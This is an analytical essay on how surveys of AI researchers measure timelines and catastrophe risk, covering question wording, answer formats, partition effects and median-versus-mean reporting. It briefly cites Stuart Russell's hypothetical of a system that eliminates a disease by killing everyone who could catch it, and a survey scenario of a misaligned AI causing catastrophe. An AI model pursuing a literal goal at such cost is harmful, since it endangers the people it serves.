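Suppose every respondent thinks there is a 60% chance of HLMI by 2100, and a 10% chance of catastrophe by then if HLMI arrives. A survey with a conditional question would report 10%, and one with an unconditional question would report 6% (60% × 10%), even though all the respondents agree.

Researchers who disagree can also arrive at the same figure. Another researcher might see only a 20% chance of HLMI by 2100, but a 30% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. That also gives 6%, although the two researchers' estimates differ by a factor of three on both questions.

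The long-run impact question has no time limit, so its answers cannot be used directly in the formula. If the first researcher's 10% covered all future time, and only half of that risk fell before 2100, the unconditional probability for this century would be 60% × 5% = 3%.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts therefore affects estimates of risk as well as dates. Someone might see a 10% chance that a catastrophe would quickly follow once machines could do all human work. Their estimate of the overall risk would reach 5% by 2047 using the 2023 forecast for HLMI, but not until 2116 using the one for FAOL.

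Multiplying the averages of a whole group can also give the wrong answer. Suppose one person puts the chance of HLMI at 90% and the conditional risk at 30%, while another puts them at 10% and 2%. Their overall risks are 27% and 0.2%, which average 13.6%. Multiplying the average chance of HLMI, 50%, by the average conditional risk, 16%, gives only 8%, because the person who thinks HLMI more likely also thinks it more dangerous. Similarly, the Summit survey found a weak tendency for attendees who expected AGI sooner to give higher estimates of existential risk.

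Surveys can attach other conditions to a forecast, such as no outside intervention in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, or a given speed of AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks. The median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, rising to 2% and 10% by 2100. Someone who shared the 2100 estimates and gave slow progress a 75% chance and rapid progress a 25% chance would put the overall risk at 4%.

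Dates can also be conditional. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Someone with exactly these views would give AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance (80% × 50%). Their overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%. The panel's conditional forecast rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so it would reach 62.5% around 2057. ESPAI's date of 2047 for HLMI does not assume that HLMI will arrive this century, so it is fairer to compare it with 2057 than with 2050, even though the definitions of AGI and HLMI differ.

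Differences in the event could account for the whole gap between ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment and the tournament experts' 3% for extinction by 2100. Someone who answered 5% in ESPAI might expect 90% of that risk to fall before 2100, and two thirds of the risk before 2100 to be extinction. Their answer to the tournament's question would then be 5% × 90% × 2/3 = 3%. To reach the superforecasters' 0.38% with the same timing, they would have to think extinction made up only about a twelfth of the risk before 2100. The definition cannot explain the gap between superforecasters and experts, because both groups answered the same question.

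## How the answer format moves the number

Researchers can agree completely about an event and still produce different figures if they give a year in one survey and a probability in another. AI Impacts tested this directly in ESPAI by randomly giving each respondent one of two formats for all questions about dates. In the fixed-years format, respondents estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

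In 2023, the 837 people given the fixed-years format produced a 50% date of 2057, 34 years after the survey. The 875 people given the fixed-probabilities format produced a 50% date of 2040, 17 years after the survey. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

### Why the two formats should agree

Suppose a researcher thinks that HLMI has a 2.7% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that a year passes without HLMI is then 0.973, and the probability of having HLMI within t years is 1 − 0.973^t. This gives one curve, from which either format takes three points:

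| Years from now | Probability of HLMI by then | Format that asks for this point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | Fixed probabilities |
| 10 | 24% | Fixed years |
| 20 | 42% | Fixed years |
| 25 | 50% | Fixed probabilities |
| 40 | 67% | Fixed years |
| 84 | 90% | Fixed probabilities |

The researcher would answer 24%, 42% and 67% in one format, and 4, 25 and 84 years in the other. Both sets of answers lie on the same curve, so both imply a 50% chance within 25 years.

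In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the format affected respondents' answers to every question about dates, as it had in their pilot studies. In their regression for that year, respondents given the fixed-probabilities format predicted HLMI about 29% sooner than those given the fixed-years format (95% interval from 1% to 49% sooner), with region, sex, citations and seniority held constant. The fixed-years format produced later dates again in 2022 and 2023.

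The gap probably doesn't come from the way AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers before averaging the curves. The fixed-years group estimated probabilities for 20 and 40 years, and its 50% date of 34 years falls between them, so that date doesn't depend on extending the curve beyond the years people considered.

Most respondents probably work out an answer when they see the question, rather than consulting a probability curve they already have in mind. Someone asked how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is within ten years may think of all the problems AI has yet to solve and give a low probability. The same person, asked for the year when HLMI will be 10% likely, may choose one quite soon because 10% sounds small, and then put the 50% date not long after it.

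Some respondents also misread the questions. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people in 2023 because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible. If HLMI has a 40% chance of arriving within 10 years, its chance of arriving within 20 can't be lower. Some of these people may have been dividing 100% among separate periods. Others could have made the same mistake unnoticed if their numbers happened to rise. For example, a respondent who meant 20% for the first decade, 30% for the second and 40% for the two decades after that should have answered 20%, 50% and 90%. If they wrote 20%, 30% and 40%, the answers would look valid but imply a much later date. This would widen the gap in the direction that AI Impacts observed, though nobody knows how many people did it.

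Earlier forecasting research found that the two formats produce different answers but did not establish which is more accurate, so AI Impacts averages the results. It has used both formats in every round, so the format cannot explain changes between rounds, but it can affect comparisons with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the format that gives earlier dates. Part of the gap between their date of 2040 and the first ESPAI's 2061 may therefore come from the format rather than from ESPAI's stricter definition of HLMI.

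### Percentages and "1-in-X" answers

ESPAI's extinction questions ask for a percentage. An experiment on the general public suggests that this format could greatly affect the answers. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, who included the experiment in their 2023 report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, first asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage.

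In a follow-up survey of the same sample, they began with ten examples of probabilities, several of them very low. The examples included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1-in-X". The median answers were:

| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1-in-X |
|---|---|---|
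| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In the second format, the median respondent considered extinction from AI a third as likely as a random baby becoming president.

The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it cannot separate their effects. To separate them, readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results suggested showing the same rare events as percentages, or keeping the 1-in-X format but using familiar examples, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a person dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the answers stayed tiny with familiar examples, the format would be responsible, and if they rose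 again, the rare examples would be.

### Whether researchers' 5% could mean almost nothing

If AI researchers are equally sensitive to the format, ESPAI's median of 5% might come from people who think extinction is extremely unlikely. In AI Impacts' account of ESPAI's methods, Grace, who leads the survey, gave several reasons to doubt this.

Rounding probably doesn't explain why the college graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction before giving 1 in 15 million. People who believe in a tiny probability, such as 0.0001%, but feel they should enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. More likely, the graduates had no settled number, and each format led them to a different one. The same could be true of researchers who have barely thought about the question.

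Grace's argument from the rest of the answers is stronger. If 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean, and many researchers gave answers that high. It would also be strange if many people sincerely put the risk above 10% while almost nobody put it around 5%.

In the 2023 survey, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. If they all meant what they said, but everyone who answered below 10% really thought the risk was negligible, the median would drop from 5% to almost zero, because 53% gave those lower answers. The mean would drop only from 16% to about 11%, since answers below 10% contribute at most about five percentage points to it. Confusion about small probabilities could therefore undermine the headline median, but not the finding that many researchers see a substantial risk.

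Grace also pointed out that, as far as she knew, researchers had observed the effect only once, and that even if it turned out to be common, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. Both points are fair. A list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents may lower answers just as a percentage scale raises them. But the effect in that single experiment was large enough to justify repeating it with AI researchers. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might apply to their respondents, although expertise and quantitative training may protect them.

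Her last argument is that people who think more about AI risk also come across other rare events, so if learning about those events has a real and lasting effect, their estimates should fall. In ESPAI, those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or higher estimates, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

A later project is a better test of whether long reflection leads to tiny risk estimates. In it, 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic, according to the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at about 0.1%, which is 30,000 times the college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million.

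An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, giving a personal view, expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that an effect much smaller than a millionfold could still matter. If the 1-in-X format lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten-thousandfold, the tournament's medians for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. The experts' median would then be slightly lower than the superforecasters', instead of eight times as high.

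Those reductions are hypothetical, but they show that the format can change even which of two groups gives the higher estimate, if it affects one group more than the other. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He still thought it important to record the figures and compare them. Comparisons are safer between groups that are likely to react to the format in the same way, such as two groups of AI researchers.

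### Five boxes for the future

Respondents to the long-run impact question divide 100% among five outcomes, one of which is "extremely bad." Someone with no opinion might put 20% on each.

Research on judgement suggests that the choice of answer boxes influences people's answers. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people lists of reasons why a car might fail to start. When they split one reason into two items, people gave the two together a higher probability than they had given the single item. Psychologists call this partition dependence. A common explanation is that people start by giving each item an equal probability and then adjust too little.

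A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each answer is a mixture of the respondent's real belief and an equal share for every box:

answer = w × equal share + (1 − w) × belief,

where w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. For someone who believes that a catastrophe has a 1% chance, a pull of 20% would have these results:

| How the question lists the outcomes | Equal share for catastrophe | Recorded answer |
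|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is one of five outcomes | 20% | 4.8% |
| Catastrophe is one of three outcomes | 33% | 7.5% |
| Extinction, disempowerment and other catastrophes are three of seven outcomes | 43% | 9.4% |
| Catastrophe either happens or does not | 50% | 10.8% |

A fairly weak pull could therefore turn a belief of 1% into an answer of about 5%, the ESPAI median. The same pull would slightly lower the answers of people who think a catastrophe is much more likely. With five boxes, someone who believed the chance was 40% would answer 36%.

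The answers are consistent with some pull towards equal shares, but not a strong one. Among academics in the 2023 ESPAI, the medians for the five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The three middle outcomes were all within five points of an equal share of 20%, but "extremely bad" got a quarter of that share. Researchers may also sincerely think the middle outcomes are about equally likely.

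The model might also help explain why the mean answer was 9% for "extremely bad" but 16% when AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. The direct question in effect has two boxes, yes and no. If the average belief was 5.5% and the pull toward equal shares was 24%, the model would give 9% with five boxes and 16% with two. But a pull of that size on everyone would make every answer to the direct question at least 12%, and half of respondents gave 5% or less. If the pull contributes to the gap, it must be much stronger for some respondents than for others. Some may answer 50% to say they have no idea.

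ESPAI doesn't show how much the list of outcomes affects the answers, because AI Impacts gave every respondent the same five. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of respondents a list that separates extinction from other extremely bad outcomes. If their total for those two outcomes exceeded the other half's answer for "extremely bad", the list would be responsible for the difference.

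The effect of changing a question is hard to predict, since some changes make almost no difference. In 2023, AI Impacts added research on bias in AI to its examples of AI safety research for half of the respondents. Both halves gave almost the same answers on how much society should prioritise such research.

Müller and Bostrom, AI Impacts, and Zhang and colleagues all gave respondents five outcomes, so the number of outcomes cannot explain why their results differ from each other. It could help explain why their results differ from those of surveys that ask about a catastrophe directly.

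### When a share of votes looks like a probability

Sometimes the answer format leads a survey's organisers, rather than its respondents, to the wrong number. In one of its first surveys, LEAP described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

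No official statistic will show which scenario came true. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists in December 2030 would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average prediction was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, which made it seem that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

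But a predicted share of votes is not a probability of winning. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, one expert might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario whatever happens, because some panelists would call even modest progress rapid. This expert sees no chance that a majority will choose it. Another expert might see a 46% chance that half the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will. This expert's expected share is also 23% (46% × 50%).

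If an expert were sure that the panel would be unanimous, the share they predict for the rapid scenario would equal the probability that the panel chooses it. A 23% chance that everyone chooses it, for example, would give an expected share of 23%. But LEAP's panel disagrees so much that unanimity is unlikely.

The question also asked which scenario would be the closest match, so a panelist could choose the rapid scenario in 2030 even if AI had cured no cancers, as long as the other two descriptions fitted worse.

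Readers raised both objections, and in November 2025 the institute corrected the report without changing the underlying answers. The institute now interprets those answers to mean that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

The distinction matters when combining the scenarios with LEAP's later forecasts of catastrophe, which had a median of 10% for 2100 if progress was rapid. Treating 23% as the probability of rapid progress would add 2.3 percentage points to the overall risk (23% × 10%). But if a scenario counts as having happened when at least half the panel chooses it, the correct addition would be zero for one of the two experts above and 4.6 points for the other.

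## Asking for a probability or asking what worries researchers

The UCL team asked, as its main question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and did not ask how likely a catastrophe was. The 3,718 people who answered wrote in their own words, so they could raise subjects the team had not thought of.

### How the UCL team sorted the answers

O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers by hand after trying software that groups texts by topic and finding it unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team refined to 51 and applied to every answer. An answer that raised several worries could go into up to three categories, so the percentages add up to about 137%.

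The table shows the eight most common worries, followed by five that could involve superintelligence:

| Worry | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misjudging what AI is |
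| General effects on society | 5.2% | Changes to relationships and social norms |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results from algorithms |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
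| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning through automation |

Existential risk came 16th, but its rank depends partly on how finely the UCL team divided related concerns into categories. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable. ESPAI's extinction-or-disempowerment question covers such an outcome, but the team counted the answer under disempowerment rather than existential risk. Another respondent wrote that AGI was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", and the team counted that answer under safety.

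Together, the last five categories cover between 4% of respondents, if they overlap as much as possible, and 12%, if they don't overlap at all. The true figure is probably near 12%, because answers rarely fell into more than one category elsewhere. Four categories about how people use AI add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. But some of these respondents, such as the one who worried about high-stakes decisions made by AI that might not share our interests, may have had present-day systems in mind.

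Some answers sorted under "malicious use" may also reflect fears of extinction. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes that few people described the misuse they had in mind. Someone afraid that terrorists would use AI to design a deadly virus might have written only "bad actors". She also acknowledges that the categories involved subjective judgement, and the team's paper doesn't report how often two people sorting the same answers agreed. But even on a generous count, almost nine in ten respondents named something other than extinction.

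Doubts about AGI explain only part of this. When asked whether AGI is inevitable, without a definition or date, 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, so the great majority of those who agreed still worried most about something else.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than as potential superintelligence. Answers to the open question cannot support the claim about superintelligence, because a person can expect superintelligence and still worry most about misinformation. Half of the respondents also called AGI inevitable.

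### The comparison with the public

The UCL team reused several questions from surveys of the British public, including one by the Office for National Statistics in 2023. For one question, respondents chose from a list the ways, if any, in which AI could have a negative impact on people's lives. Researchers and the public had the same top three choices: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while researchers' was reduced social contact.

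Researchers and the public disagreed much more about the benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or matched the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Less than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not improve people's lives at all.

O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison between researchers and the public too precisely, because the researchers worked in 92 countries and the public sample was British. They did, however, find no substantial differences between the answers of researchers in the United Kingdom and those of researchers elsewhere. The comparison covers the questions with fixed answers but not the open one. It shows that researchers and the public recognise similar everyday harms, but it does not show whether they agree about extinction.

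### One researcher who fits both surveys

Suppose a computer-vision researcher took both surveys. She is almost certain that AI-generated videos will mislead voters in the next few elections. She thinks HLMI may arrive around 2060 and will probably do more good than harm, but she sees some chance that people lose control of it. When asked about its long-run impact, she puts 10% on extremely good, 40% on good, 25% on neutral, 20% on bad and 5% on extremely bad. Her other answers might look like this:

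| Survey | Question | Her answer | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Probability of an "extremely bad" long-run impact | 5% | Median of 5% |
| ESPAI | Concern that false information deserves | Extreme | 86% said substantial or extreme |
| UCL | Balance of benefits and risks | More benefits | 54% said the same |
| UCL | Whether AGI is inevitable | Agree | 51% agreed |
| UCL | The one thing that most worries her | Misinformation | 8.8% said the same |

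These answers are consistent. She names misinformation first because it is already happening and she can do something about it, and neither reason makes extinction less likely than 5%.

The 2023 ESPAI shows the same combination of views. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% considering it a substantial or extreme concern. When the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose developers set its goals wrongly came seventh. These respondents were part of the sample whose median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%.

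Other ESPAI answers also resemble those from UCL. ESPAI asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the UCL survey, both hype and poor public understanding came ahead of existential risk.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, thought it seemed contradictory that so many respondents gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance but were mostly concerned about other things. He wrote that he would feel "extreme" concern if he believed in a 10% chance of extinction, and that he does feel it. With about eight billion people alive, even a 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so someone who ranked worries by expected deaths would probably not put misinformation first.

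The hypothetical researcher is therefore consistent only if she doesn't rank her worries that way. Some evidence suggests that AI researchers separate how serious a problem is from how soon it needs work. ESPAI respondents read Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system may carry out a request to the letter and still not do what people want. For example, a system told to eliminate a disease might do so by killing everyone who could catch it. Some 41% of respondents called this a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. But they did not generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

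Many respondents may also not fully believe their own percentages. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside AI companies, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses 5% or 10% this way might feel no special dread. To find out how common this is, a survey would have to ask the same people for a probability and their main worry, and ask why they ranked the worries as they did.

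### Whether ESPAI's questions suggest the danger

Critics of ESPAI object that it asks leading questions. A respondent who had never thought about extinction reads that AI might cause it and is then asked for a probability. Thomas Dietterich, who declined his invitation for similar reasons, told Scientific American that the survey focused on how much people should worry, when it should have analysed the risks carefully. He also disliked being told to assume that HLMI will exist, because not every researcher takes that for granted. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

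The assumption about HLMI does not seem to have produced the 5%. ESPAI's extinction-or-disempowerment question omits that assumption, yet its median was at least as high and its mean was higher. Respondents who thought the danger imaginary could also answer 0%. Dietterich's point about how people use the results is stronger, because extinction is so bad that a median of 1% could still have made an alarming headline.

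Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, objected instead that the questions didn't specify how or when AI would cause extinction or what it could do. Each respondent therefore has to invent a scenario before judging its probability, and two people who both answer 5% may have imagined very different ones. Describing a particular scenario would solve that problem, but vivid details can make an event seem more likely.

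O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that ESPAI treats AI researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future, and that this approach reveals very little about researchers' uncertainty or the variety of their views and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

A probability doesn't show what a person is afraid of or how carefully they estimated it. But ESPAI did record a wide variety of views. The probabilities for "extremely bad" varied widely, and 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The eleven scenarios also let people express concern about inequality, bias or authoritarian rule without giving a probability, and 115 respondents added a scenario of their own.

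AI Impacts replies that the questionnaire is less focused on extinction than its critics believe. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, considered misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction, and the question specifically about extinction came at the end. This order answers the complaint that the survey steers everyone towards doom from the start. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about leading questions, because the list of everyday risks included the AI catastrophe described above, and everyone who answered the long-run impact question saw human extinction given as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

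AI Impacts has made the anonymised data public, so the random assignment could be used to test whether thinking about everyday harms first made extinction seem less likely. If it did, the half who saw the list should have given lower probabilities on the long-run impact question than the half who did not. Testing the effect of the example would take a new experiment that gave some respondents a permanent worldwide dictatorship as the example instead of extinction.

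AI Impacts also gives two reasons for asking researchers to guess:

- People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, it would be reassuring, so it is worth checking.
- Governments have to decide whether to hurry a technology along or regulate it, and either decision rests on a guess about its dangers. Guesses from many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

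Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering. AI Impacts largely accepts this. It describes the forecasts as rough estimates and often favors following them up with more thorough analysis over acting on the exact numbers. Dietterich, too, wants funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit, so they disagree more about whether the rough numbers help or mislead in the meantime than about what should happen next.

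Some critics also suspect the organisers' motives. Part of AI Impacts' funding comes from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and often treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any funder. The survey questions are public, so readers can judge the wording without settling the question of motive.

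### What a single worry leaves out

Asking for one worry avoids suggesting an answer, but it misses every worry that a person ranks second or lower. The UCL survey shows how much this can matter. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% of respondents chose misinformation from the list of possible harms, and 65% chose the use of personal data without consent. In the open question, only 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy.

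Respondents therefore chose misinformation from the list about nine times as often as they named it in the open question, and chose data use about 16 times as often as they named privacy. If existential risk followed the same pattern, the 3.4% who named it would correspond to between 30% and 55% choosing it from a list. That range is too wide to use as an estimate, and people may drop an unlikely harm from their shortlist sooner than a familiar one. But the comparison shows that many researchers could worry about extinction even if few worry about it most.

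ESPAI also suggests how much the open question might miss. In 2023, 38% of its respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. Suppose the same was true of the researchers in the UCL survey, and that this 38% included everyone whose answer fell into the five categories related to superintelligence, who made up at most 12% of the sample. Then at least 26% of the sample, or about two thirds of the 38%, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance but named some other worry.

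An open question also has biases. People tend to write what comes to mind first, which may be something from the news or from their own work. Asking what "most worries you" also leaves each respondent to decide how much weight to give to how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it might come. ESPAI's question about the eleven scenarios has the same problem. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether respondents found a scenario concerning because it was likely or because it would be disastrous.

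The UCL question is better for finding out what worries researchers, and a government choosing which problems to discuss with them could reasonably start with the answers. But the question can't measure how likely researchers think extinction is.

### Statements to agree or disagree with

Other surveys ask how strongly people agree with a statement. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) included one of the few such statements about a catastrophe. It asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether it was "plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause" a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed.

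The scale had four points: agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option to make people consider where they stood, and told them to choose a "weakly" answer if they leaned only slightly. The 36% therefore includes people who barely agreed. Respondents could also call the question ill-posed or say they knew too little, and the percentage excludes those who did. The results come from 327 people, about 5% of those who qualified by having written at least two recent papers at the field's main venues.

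"Plausible" has no fixed probability. Two researchers might both see a 3% chance of such a catastrophe, but only one might call it plausible. Some respondents also objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. Someone with that objection might disagree with the statement despite expecting a disaster.

Other respondents thought the comparison to nuclear war was too strong and would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% underestimates the share of people who are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is reasonable for negative effects in general, but these respondents don't add to the number who expect a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

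The result is hard to compare with the 2022 ESPAI, which took place the same summer. In that survey, 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, more than the share of NLP researchers who found a catastrophe plausible. This is unexpected because, over the same period, a disaster as bad as nuclear war should be at least as likely as extinction. But the NLP statement covered only this century and did not ask people to assume HLMI. The two surveys also asked different groups of researchers, whose opinions may really differ.

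NLP researchers were more likely to expect great change than catastrophe. Of those surveyed, 73% agreed that automation could plausibly transform society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most also expected their field to do more good than harm, as did most respondents to the UCL survey and ESPAI.

The AAAI survey was about the route to AGI. It accompanied the Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, whose report came out in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder, 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 53% were in North America. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Scaling up means using more computing power and data without changing the basic method.

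This is evidence about how AGI might arrive, and only indirectly about when. A researcher could expect AGI to need new ideas and still think those ideas will come soon, so the result doesn't conflict with 51% of UCL respondents calling AGI inevitable. It also doesn't directly bear on ESPAI's long-run impact question, which assumes HLMI will arrive.

In another AAAI question, which was closer to the subject of risk, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. But they might have chosen this because they fear extinction, dislike biased hiring software or think AGI is a distraction.

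Some scales do cover the long run. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling company, asked 216 computer science professors how optimistic they were about where "we will land with AI in the end". Grace and colleagues report that 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% somewhat or extremely pessimistic. These answers show which way most of the professors lean, but not how likely they think the worst outcome is. A professor who is nearly certain of a modest improvement could answer "somewhat optimistic", and so could one who sees a 90% chance of a golden age and a 10% chance of extinction.

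The same limitation applies to the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of American public opinion with the views of 1,013 AI experts. Pew asked how positive people felt about AI's effects on various parts of society. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Someone could feel positive about AI's effects on medicine or education, and want more regulation because of fraud or privacy, while giving almost any probability of extinction.

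Asking about risks and benefits separately reveals more than using a single scale from good to bad. Luye Bao and colleagues did this in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues also describe. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. On a single scale, many of these scientists might have chosen the middle, as might people who expect AI to make little difference.

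## How thousands of answers become one headline figure

A survey that asks for probabilities produces hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its organisers have to choose how to summarise them. In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so reporting the mean instead of the median more than triples the headline figure.

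### What the median and the mean measure

Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by five, or 76% ÷ 5 = 15.2%. The most worried researcher contributes 12 of those 15.2 points, and the other four all gave answers below the mean.

If the most worried researcher had answered 100%, the mean would rise to 23.2%, but the median would stay at 5%. Sceptics cannot pull the mean down nearly as far, because no answer can be below 0%. If the researcher who said 1% had said one in a million, the mean would fall by only 0.2 points.

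The median describes a typical respondent, so it suits claims about what researchers think. The mean is more useful to someone who has to make a decision and has no reason to trust one respondent over another, because it is the estimate they would get on average by picking a respondent at random. But the mean gives full weight to careless high answers, including any answer of 50% that only meant "no idea".

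The median depends only on the middle of the group, so it can stay the same even when answers elsewhere change a lot. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The median was 5% in both years. In 2022, that 9% of respondents contributed at least 4.5 points of the 14% mean, nearly a third.

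The median can be less stable than the mean, though. If 55 people out of 100 answer 1% and 45 answer 99%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 45%. If six people switch from 1% to 99%, the median jumps to 99% while the mean rises only to 51%.

### Opposite headlines from the same answers

Organisers can also report the share of respondents above some threshold. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents leaned towards good outcomes from HLMI, and 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the optimists, 48% also gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance, so about a third of all respondents (68% × 48% = 33%) count towards both an optimistic headline and an alarming one.

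The 68% is the share of respondents who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, not the probability of a good outcome. Someone who gave good outcomes 41% and bad ones 40% counts as an optimist, as does someone who gave them 95% and 1%. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, respondents on average gave good outcomes a 50% chance, including 24 points for extremely good ones, and bad outcomes a 31% chance, including 14 points for extremely bad ones. They gave a neutral outcome 18%.

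In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance. On the extinction-or-disempowerment question, between 41% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version. Scientific American quotes Grace as saying that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Most respondents do if a 5% chance is enough to count as a concern, but roughly half or fewer do if it takes 10%.

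Many people answer exactly 10%, so the share who answer "at least 10%" is larger than the share who answer "more than 10%". Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results, but only "at least" can be right. In the version of the question about losing control of AI, the reported share was 51% and the median answer was 10%. If 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

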